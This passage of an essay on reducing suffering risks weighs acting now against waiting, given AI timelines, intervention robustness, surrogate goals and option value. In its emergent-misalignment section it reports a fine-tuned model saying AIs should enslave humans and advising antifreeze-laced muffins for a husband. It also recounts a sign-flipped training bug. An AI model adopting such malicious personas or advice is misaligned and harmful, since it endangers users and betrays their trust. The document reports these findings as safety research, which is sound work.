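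METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

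In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system its company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. Even his version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer. The surprise may mean that AI is moving faster than almost anyone thought, or that the model wasn't very good. The group has not settled on an explanation of where the model went wrong.

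Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that richer data from Anthropic's rival OpenAI showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. The magazine also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, but it treats the overthrow of a government by the spring as an outlying view even among people who fear AI most.

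In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the work that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. He finds that it is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI manages much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts of fast progress require. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but the evidence covers only a few months, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

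Broader panels predicted later dates, even for a modest milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that began in April 2026, asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All answered before METR's November report. For AGI itself, MacAskill's 2025 essay cites a forecast from the site Metaculus that gives a 77 per cent chance by 2045, leaving an almost one-in-four chance that it arrives later or never.

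If the fast forecasts are right, we are already in the "years before" of Baumann's first step. Few of the researchers a charity starts training now will do much before 2028. Its best options would be work that AI companies or governments could adopt within months, and money kept in reserve in case the transition doesn't settle everything. If the slow forecasts are right, his original advice still looks good. A donor with fifteen or twenty years can train people who train others, and can wait to see which s-risks become more concrete before paying for narrow interventions.

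But none of these milestones is a point of no return. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, for example, would not by itself decide the legal status of digital minds. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, and a 50 per cent chance that such an early transition settles s-risks. The chance that s-risks are settled this way is then about 33 per cent. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. By November the head of Anthropic had called for one, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

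The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He concludes that, whichever forecast is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the crucial events come later. For people trying to reduce suffering, this counts against both spending everything next year and putting everything into a fund for 2050.

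### A calculation with early settlement

An example with invented values can illustrate how likely early settlement must be before waiting stops making sense. A donor has one unit to spend. Spending it now achieves 1 if the AI transition settles the outcome, and 0.2 if it doesn't, because much of the early work will have been badly aimed. Holding the money until after the transition achieves nothing if the outcome is already settled, and 1.5*u* if it is still open, where *u* is the chance that the savings are still usable.

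With a 40 per cent chance of early settlement, spending now is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1.5 × *u* = 0.9*u*, so it is better if *u* is above 0.58. With a 60 per cent chance, spending now is worth 0.68 and waiting at most 0.6, so waiting is worse even if the savings are perfectly safe (*u* = 1).

| Chance of early settlement | Value of spending now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if *u* exceeds |
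|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.35*u* | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.20*u* | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.90*u* | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75*u* | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.60*u* | never |

The cut-off is about 57 per cent, but it depends on the assumptions. If later work achieves 3 instead of 1.5, waiting can be the better choice even at 60 per cent, provided that *u*, the chance that savings are usable in futures where the outcome is still open, is above 0.57. Several powers and some ordinary institutions are more likely to have survived in those futures, so *u* may be higher than a donor's general estimate of whether a fund would survive the transition.

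If the transition comes around 2045, the donor has an option that the example leaves out, which is to save for fifteen years and then spend in the run-up to the transition. If work at that time is 1.5 times as effective as work today, it achieves 1.5 if the transition settles the matter and 0.3 if not. Saving then beats spending now whenever the money has a better than two-in-three chance of lasting until the run-up, however likely early settlement is. The fund has to survive fifteen years of fairly ordinary politics, but not the transition itself. Even with a 60 per cent chance of early settlement, a fund that is 90 per cent likely to last achieves 0.68 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 0.92, against 0.68 for spending today. If the transition comes in 2027, there is no later run-up to save for, and the donor has only the options in the table.

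## How early action can miss or do harm

The last calculation gave badly aimed work a value of 0.2, which treats it as wasteful but harmless. Early work can also make things worse. If its value is −0.5 when the AI transition leaves the outcome open, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the transition settles the outcome, spending now is worth only 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Waiting then becomes the better choice once the savings have an 11 per cent chance of staying usable, compared with 58 per cent in the last calculation.

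Early work can fail in three ways. It can address the wrong risk, for example, if a group spends ten years on the treatment of digital workers but the first s-risk comes from a vengeful dictator. It can address the right risk with methods that become obsolete, such as a safety technique for a kind of AI system that nobody builds any more. Or it can add to the suffering it was supposed to reduce. The first two failures waste donors' money, but the third could do damage far greater than the amount spent.

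### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

In the short memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025), DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for its doing net good doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. He worries most about undiscovered ways an intervention could backfire. Following a framework by Anni Leskelä, he divides robustness into two parts.

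An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target variable (the feature of the world that someone wants to change) in the intended direction would be good. It has implementation robustness if it moves that variable as intended and does not affect other variables in ways that could outweigh the benefit. For instance, lowering a patient's blood pressure may be good, even if a particular drug for doing so ruins the kidneys.

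DiGiovanni's example of a failure of outcome robustness is the choice between space colonisation by humans and by misaligned AI. The two could differ in so many ways that even someone who could choose between them wouldn't know which would be better. His example of a failure of implementation robustness is AI safety work, which might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk that AI disempowers humanity. Such work might also prevent an AI takeover but make extinction from another cause more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

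### Near misses and general alignment work

Work on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals that people intend, could reduce s-risks by preventing an uncontrolled AI from exploiting digital minds or starting a destructive conflict. But the Center on Long-Term Risk considers general alignment work unlikely to be robustly positive, partly because an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it. Alignment would also help a malevolent ruler control powerful AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that aligning AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

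Alignment could also end in a near miss, where an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that produces more suffering than an AI indifferent to humans would. Brian Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering. In one, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign and it minimises everything people care about. In the other, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, and the AI fills the universe with slightly abnormal minds that suffer from depression or schizophrenia. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to do either.

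Tomasik also offers a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Values that oppose suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign error that reversed those values would produce the maximum suffering. If the chance of such an error is above one in a million, their existence does more harm than good in expectation.

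This calculation is less alarming for suffering reducers than it sounds, because it compares a world that cares about suffering with one that doesn't care at all, which no donor can bring about. Nearly everyone already objects to torture, so reversing ordinary human values would be catastrophic whether or not a small movement had made people care somewhat more. The calculation is more relevant to unusual concerns. If advocates persuade people to care about insects, an AI with reversed values might torment insects too.

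There is some evidence that sign errors happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a low-stakes case from 2019 in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them instead. There is no comparable evidence that such a bug could lead to astronomical suffering, which would require people to miss the error or be unable to correct it.

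More alignment research could raise or lower the risk of a near miss, depending on how much has already been done. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI at human values, and zero with perfect alignment. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak the world is on. Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. A nearly aligned AI might at least know to avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition. General alignment work therefore does poorly on outcome robustness, at least if reducing suffering is the only aim. Research specifically on preventing near misses does better, such as having independent teams specify an AI's goals and compare the results.

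### Advocacy for digital minds

Persuading people that digital minds matter should lead to better treatment of those minds if companies are going to create them anyway, but it can also lead people to create more of them. Tomasik points out that a society that values both digital and biological minds would fill the universe with more minds than one that values only biological minds, if digital minds take fewer resources to run. More of them would then suffer if something went wrong with their design.

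He illustrates the effect with cows. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, so simulating 28 cows might take as much computing power as simulating one human. If so, anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a human's would consider a universe of misconfigured cows worse than one of misconfigured humans. He calls the arithmetic crude because the computing power needed may depend on something other than the number of neurons.

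Early advocates can probably avoid doing harm by choosing a narrower goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the most robust way to address wild animal suffering on other planets is to make future people more willing to help the animals if humanity settles space, without making settlement more likely. Advocates for digital minds could similarly promote the norm that whoever creates such a mind must not let it suffer, without taking a position on whether creating many happy ones would be good.

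Even advocates who choose a good target can't control how their converts pursue it. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. According to an account Tomasik quotes, the practice has become a business in which hunters trap birds, sell them for release and catch them again. This is evidence that compassion can cause harm, although Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering today than it causes.

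Early action may also provoke hostile polarisation. If people who want to limit space exploration lobby against people who want to expand it, their efforts may cancel out. Polarisation can also do net harm, because a political party that comes to see protection for digital minds as its opponents' cause may reject measures it would have accepted from a neutral expert. Climate policy in the United States is a discouraging precedent, but the argument that the same could happen with digital minds so far rests only on analogy.

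An early framing might also be hard to change. If the first campaign that most people hear of demands votes for chatbots, legislators may associate even a ban on cruel experiments with that demand. A later group with a better proposal would first have to undo this impression. This argument about public debate is plausible, but nobody can yet measure how long such an impression would last.

### Training out spite

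Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group. A spiteful AI might create suffering because it values suffering, or it might choose a damaging conflict over a peaceful settlement. Developers could produce such a system by accident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes how rewarding competitors by rank encourages spite, because one player can gain by making another do worse.

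Reducing spite in AIs seems like a good goal, and it may remain good even if alignment fails, since a misaligned AI without spite has one less reason to hurt anyone. But according to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, misaligned competitors might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that they regard as less spiteful. An AI that never punishes anyone may also be unable to deter attacks. The Center's researchers judged work on reducing spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". Removing spite only from misaligned systems would be safer, but developers would have to know which systems were misaligned.

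The evidence on implementation is better than for most of these proposals, and it gives reason for caution. Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples, to change one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on examples of narrow misbehaviour often take on generally malicious personas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions a case study in which this happened even though the training data contained no misaligned behaviour. An attempt to train away spite could therefore change far more of a system's character than the developers intended. The same review describes a technique called inoculation prompting that can prevent some of this spread.

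### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players dares or swerves. Each pair of payoffs lists Player 1's first.

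| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Without an agreement, no rational player 2 would concede, because swerving always gives player 2 a higher payoff. But the agreement includes conceding because the total payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome. The players write down "dare" or "swerve" and reveal their choices together. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and receives 3 from player 1, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise makes both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

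Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The players therefore don't have to agree on who would have backed down. If each is sure that the other would swerve, each expects 5 and would refuse to settle by a coin toss, which is worth 3 on average. But the agreement still gives 5 to a player who is right, and −2 instead of −9 to one who is wrong. The main assumption is that both players can bind themselves to the agreement.

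Surrogate goals, the changes to an AI's preferences mentioned earlier as an example of direct work, are a special case. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the threat fails and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing. With s-risks, the hope is to turn a threat to create suffering into a threat to do something harmless.

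In his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) avoid two ways that attempts to reduce conflict can backfire. Making an AI demand more makes conflict more likely, and making it demand less means others can exploit it. Surrogate goals are meant to leave demands unchanged. This is a stronger argument for outcome robustness than there is for any of the other three proposals.

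Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether language models can implement a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether the model was equally likely to give in to each. Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly, but fine-tuning worked well. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then answers the translation without seeing the original.

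The researchers also looked for side effects in situations where money might be burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, fine-tuning by about 9 per cent, and the simple prompt by more than 10 per cent when the model answered without reasoning first. So a method can produce the intended behaviour and still disturb other behaviour, which is what the second half of implementation robustness is about.

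These experiments also show how quickly methods can become obsolete. Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, and ten years later the experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer systems had already overtaken. The three-step procedure may outlast these models because it works through instructions around the model. However, the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing, while a real negotiation would allow many other responses.

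SPIs can also raise demands indirectly. An AI that expects an SPI to soften any conflict might demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource instead of half, much as insured drivers may take more risks. If the other side hasn't joined the arrangement, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have proposed conditions that would rule this out, but they haven't settled which of them is needed.

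### When waiting is irreversible too

Some suffering reducers respond to all these dangers by keeping some of their work private. A detailed account of which threats would be most effective against a compassionate AI could also help someone who wants to make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk keeps private much of its research on when and how to intervene. It also plans to keep private a test of how well AI systems can do research on SPIs, because the test might help companies improve AI reasoning in general. Both precautions are based on argument rather than a known case of misuse. Secrecy also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice when an intervention does more harm than good.

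Doing nothing is also risky. If no advocates take part when governments write the first rules for digital minds, the companies that own those minds will frame the issue, and their framing may stick just as firmly. In bargaining, surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other commitments, because an AI has less reason to keep its demands modest once it knows threats can no longer hurt it. Two AIs could also each commit to demanding 60 per cent before either had verified what the other had done, and later research would come too late to help them.

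An ordinary safety rule could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In an example from the SPI agenda, a company forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible protection against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal because no one could approve it. Someone who considered this beforehand could ask for an exception that allows surrogate goals when no human is available.

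This reply shows that waiting has a downside, but it doesn't show that any particular action is worth taking. If an intervention is just as likely to do a certain amount of harm as the same amount of good, its expected value is zero, however close the deadline. Some philosophers think we are in an even worse position with nearly all actions, a problem they call cluelessness. A deadline is a reason to act only when there is some reason to think the effect will be good.

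A middle course is to take small, reversible steps. The exception to the company's rule is one such step, because the company can delete it. The reauthorisation clauses that Forethought favours apply the same idea to treaties. DiGiovanni plans to look for clear mistakes in current models, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, and to share what he finds with companies' safety teams. He avoids trying to change how AI systems bargain in general because the side effects could be large. According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, AI systems might even delay commitments that would have made an SPI possible.

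A step that takes little effort can still be irreversible. Someone can publish a dangerous idea in an afternoon and be unable to withdraw it once others have copied it. Reversible steps may also achieve little. DiGiovanni accepts that clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and that tests on today's models may reveal little about later ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk also tries to identify developments that would signal when a larger intervention is safe. That helps only if enough people are ready to respond, and the organisation reported in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that very limited staff capacity was holding back its work on SPIs.

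## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting makes most sense when an action is irreversible and better information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, explained why for environmental decisions. A government that preserves wild land can still develop it next year, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it now has an extra value that a planner who compares only today's average estimates will miss.

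Economists call this extra value "option value", or "quasi-option value" when they want to distinguish it from related ideas. In a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD explains that it requires uncertainty, a step that cannot be reversed, and a chance to learn more before taking that step. It does not depend on a dislike of risk.

### Waiting for information that comes by itself

Suppose a donor can fund an intervention against some s-risk, and the intervention has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Funding it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Let *q* be the chance that waiting reveals whether the intervention is good or bad, and *w* the chance that the opportunity is still open afterwards. If the opportunity is still open and the donor has learned which it is, they act only in the good case, for an average of 0.6 ×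 10 = 6. If they haven't learned this, they act anyway, for an average of 2. Waiting is therefore worth *w*(6*q* + 2(1 − *q*)), or *w*(2 + 4*q*), which is more than 2 whenever *w* exceeds 1/(1 + 2*q*).

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth (*q*) | Waiting wins if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

The 4 in the formula is the harm that a well-informed donor avoids (0.4 × 10). If the bad case were worth 0 instead of −10, acting now would be worth 6 and waiting only 6*w*, so waiting could be better only if the donor had another good use for the money. Irreversibility is just as important. If the donor could stop the intervention and repair all the damage on learning the truth, acting at once would be worth 2 + 4*q*, with no risk of losing the opportunity. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for actions that might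 do lasting harm, such as publishing a dangerous idea, and weakest for a research grant that may achieve nothing.

Option value can also favour acting now. A government that cuts pollution now can relax the limits if people later turn out to care little about the ecosystem, but if it waits, the ecosystem may be gone. Similarly, Forethought's proposed temporary ban on acquiring space resources requires political work now so that somebody can decide later with better information.

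### Small trials

The calculation above assumes that information arrives at the same rate whatever the donor does, which is often untrue. Suppose that *w* is 0.7 and that a donor who merely waits has a 10 per cent chance of learning the truth. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.68, less than the 2 from acting at once.

Suppose the donor can spend a tenth of the resources on a pilot that has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth. The pilot is worth a tenth of 2, or 0.2. The remaining nine tenths are worth 0.9 × 0.7 × (2 + 4 × 0.5) = 2.52, for a total of 2.72. The pilot beats both alternatives, and it would still beat immediate full-scale action if that chance were only 22 per cent.

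Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or none. People trying to reduce suffering can nearly always take partial action, so comparing only spending everything now with saving everything may leave out the best option.

A pilot can also destroy the opportunity it was meant to explore. If a trial campaign for digital minds alarms the companies that own them, *w* might fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The plan is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.64, slightly worse than passive waiting. Some small pilots also carry the full risk of the larger project. For example, posting a tenth of a dangerous idea online may be as dangerous as posting all of it.

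### What time, reflection and practice can teach

People working to reduce suffering will learn some of what they need to know no matter what they do. In ten years they will know much more about which companies and governments lead in AI, how AI systems make decisions, and whether laws on digital minds are likely. A donor can save money in the meantime and follow the news.

MacAskill's remark that donors get most new knowledge without paying for it applies to this kind of information. His examples in *When should an effective altruist donate?* are the spread of randomised trials, progress in social science and the founding of charity evaluators such as GiveWell. But those all came from fields with many researchers. Hardly anybody outside a field of fewer than 50 people is studying which bargaining methods would prevent an AI from carrying out a cruel threat, so a donor who waits for others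 to answer that question may wait a long time.

Answering other questions depends more on thought than on new events. Researchers still have to work out which conditions stop a safe Pareto improvement from raising each side's demands, and how bad a near miss would be compared with other failures of alignment. Leaving money in an index fund doesn't help answer either question, though it might if AI systems could later do the thinking. Even then, someone would have to judge their answers. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik writes that even after many years of study, his estimates of how much good various options do still change by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 or 100, and sometimes change sign. Waiting is valuable in the example above because the estimate can change sign. He considers this growth in understanding the most important reason for young altruists to be patient.

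People can learn some things only by trying. Nobody can tell from theory how a company's safety team will respond to a proposal, or which other behaviours a training method will affect. Oesterheld and colleagues had to test surrogate goals in language models to learn which methods work. With a working version, they could also try a refinement that nobody would otherwise have thought to build, where they first trained the model to translate surrogate threats into ordinary ones.

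Tomasik makes the same point about activism, which he calls one of the best ways to learn about the world. He recommends doing things now while reserving plenty of time for reflection. This is sensible advice, though it works better for activities that give quick feedback, since a campaign whose results nobody can assess for thirty years is a poor pilot.

### Which work gains from an early start

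Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asks which kinds of work should be done early and which late. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. She would not be at fault for failing to foresee this, but she would have left herself exposed to bad luck.

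Four other effects favour an early start. Course setting means discovering that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and turning it, which is more useful the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, better management and political influence, and favours starting early if the gains last and take little effort to maintain. Growth includes recruiting people, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. Serial depth means that some research proceeds in stages, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this last effect, because the examples he knows from business cover a couple of years at most.

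He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, but even if the true differences are several times smaller, an organisation should care more about what its staff do this year than about whether it spends 4 or 6 per cent of its funds.

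Ord allows several exceptions. A field may need some specialist research early on to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Early results can also win academic respect, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to keep its members. He counts all of these as course setting and growth. Much of today's research on s-risks is exploratory in this way, so the tenfold penalty may apply to little of it. The penalty would apply to writing a detailed technical standard for digital workers before anyone knows how they will be designed.

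When Ord wrote the essay, the median respondent in a survey of 174 experts expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them said 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough to recruit and train a generation. Twelve of those years have now passed. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord still thought that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how a community divides up its work than for what each person does. One group can prepare for a transition in 2028 while another trains students for one in 2045, so the community as a whole doesn't have to bet on a single date, even though each group does.

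The haste consideration, an argument for acting sooner, also rests on growth. In a blog post for 80,000 Hours, M. Wage argued that someone who persuades one other person to become an equally committed and effective altruist does as much good as they would through a lifetime of their own altruism. If persuading someone takes two years, a naive calculation implies that starting two years earlier doubles the number of altruists in the long run.

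Tomasik objects that growth eventually levels off. In his example, a quantity grows over successive years from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, and then stays at 50 for another fifteen years. Someone who sees only the beginning will think that each year of delay halves the result. But starting one year earlier raises the total over the whole period from 884 to 933, a gain of just 5.5 per cent. He adds that many movements don't even hold their peak, such as Occupy Wall Street, which was prominent only briefly.

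Tomasik also applies the haste argument to the past. If a movement in 1975 was growing by 50 per cent a year, the naive calculation makes one year of work then as valuable as almost 200,000 years of work in 2005. The work of a founder such as Peter Singer, whose writing helped to start the modern animal-rights movement, might come close to that value, but hardly anyone else's would. Even without Singer, Tomasik presumes, the movement would have emerged in some form.

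This is a good reply if the benefits add up over a long period. It is much weaker if AGI permanently sets civilisation's values at some date, because the outcome then depends on how much support a cause has on that date. Tomasik recognises this exception, and his series shows how much it matters.

| Year in which AGI arrives | Movement's size | Size with a start one year earlier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
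| 4 | 7 | 14 | 100% |
| 5 | 14 | 24 | 71% |
| 7 | 36 | 46 | 28% |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | none |

The haste consideration is nearly right for a young movement that faces an early lock-in, but it hardly matters if the movement will reach its natural size before the lock-in. A field of fewer than 50 people looks young, but it may be small because few people find its aims attractive, in which case it is already near its natural size.

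Tomasik also warns against turning one organisation's urgency into a general rule. Nate Soares said he would very likely prefer that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, receive $10 million immediately rather than $20 million in five years. This implies that money loses about 15 per cent of its value to the institute each year. Tomasik finds Soares's reasons sensible but points out that new opportunities appear as old ones close, so a donor who misses this one can fund something else.

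### Emergent misalignment as a test case

A recent discovery in AI safety shows how learning by waiting and learning by doing can combine. In 2024 Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, was studying how much language models can report about their own behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers first trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on examples of people who preferred a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $50. The model then described its approach to decisions as bold and risk-seeking, although the training data never used such words.

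Next they trained it on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked, the resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. They had not expected this, so they began asking it harmless questions about other subjects. The model sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Emergent misalignment got its name from these results. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, called the discovery totally accidental.

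OpenAI soon reproduced the result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, from car maintenance to health, and tested it with 44 questions. All eight produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers produced none. The effect appeared once 75 per cent of the code answers or 25 per cent of the health answers were bad. An internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5 per cent were bad, before the ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reversed nearly all of the misalignment.

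Nobody could have made this discovery ten years earlier by spending more, because there was no suitable model to train. Even among the models of the time, Quanta Magazine reports a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and none in GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code and analysed more than a million responses. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

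But the link with size is now in doubt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. The discovery needed a capable model that would answer questions on any subject, but it may not have needed a very large one.

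The discovery also needed people who were already running experiments. The researchers were investigating self-knowledge when they noticed an odd score, and they had the skills to follow it up as they had earlier ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper. Its interest in suffering gave it a reason to pursue the subject, since it regards malicious personas as an especially worrying failure of alignment. It later led work on inoculation prompting, in which the training examples openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this cut misaligned answers in one model from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, though targeted prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

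Anyone could read the paper in 2025 without having funded it, which is a decent argument for waiting if a small donor's questions also interest large laboratories. The argument is weaker for questions about spite or threats, which may interest only people trying to reduce suffering. Reading a paper also doesn't give people the skill to run the next experiment.

The first results can mislead as well. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same responses with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and obtained misalignment rates between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent. When they trained a small model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular aesthetic tastes, they still measured rates of 4.5 to 5.9 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a model almost immediately, but that the length of the responses largely explained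 the apparent improvement. OpenAI's comparison with correct advice makes it unlikely that the whole phenomenon is a measurement error. But a donor who had committed a large budget based on the first paper would have been relying on numbers that researchers were still disputing in late 2026.

A pilot quickly loses value as its evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example always gives a verdict, but the verdict is right only 75 per cent of the time. Following it yields 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 instead of the earlier 4, and the plan is still worth about 2.4. If the verdict is right 60 per cent of the time, following it yields 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as ignoring it. The plan is then worth about 1.5, and the donor would have done better to act at once or pay for a better test.

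### Measuring without intervening

Much useful practice involves no change to any AI system that the public uses. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* sets out such a programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The programme covers "s-risk-conducive properties", features that would make an advanced AI system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. Some are tendencies, such as spite or a readiness to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers too harshly. Others are missing abilities, such as the ability to find an agreement that benefits both sides.

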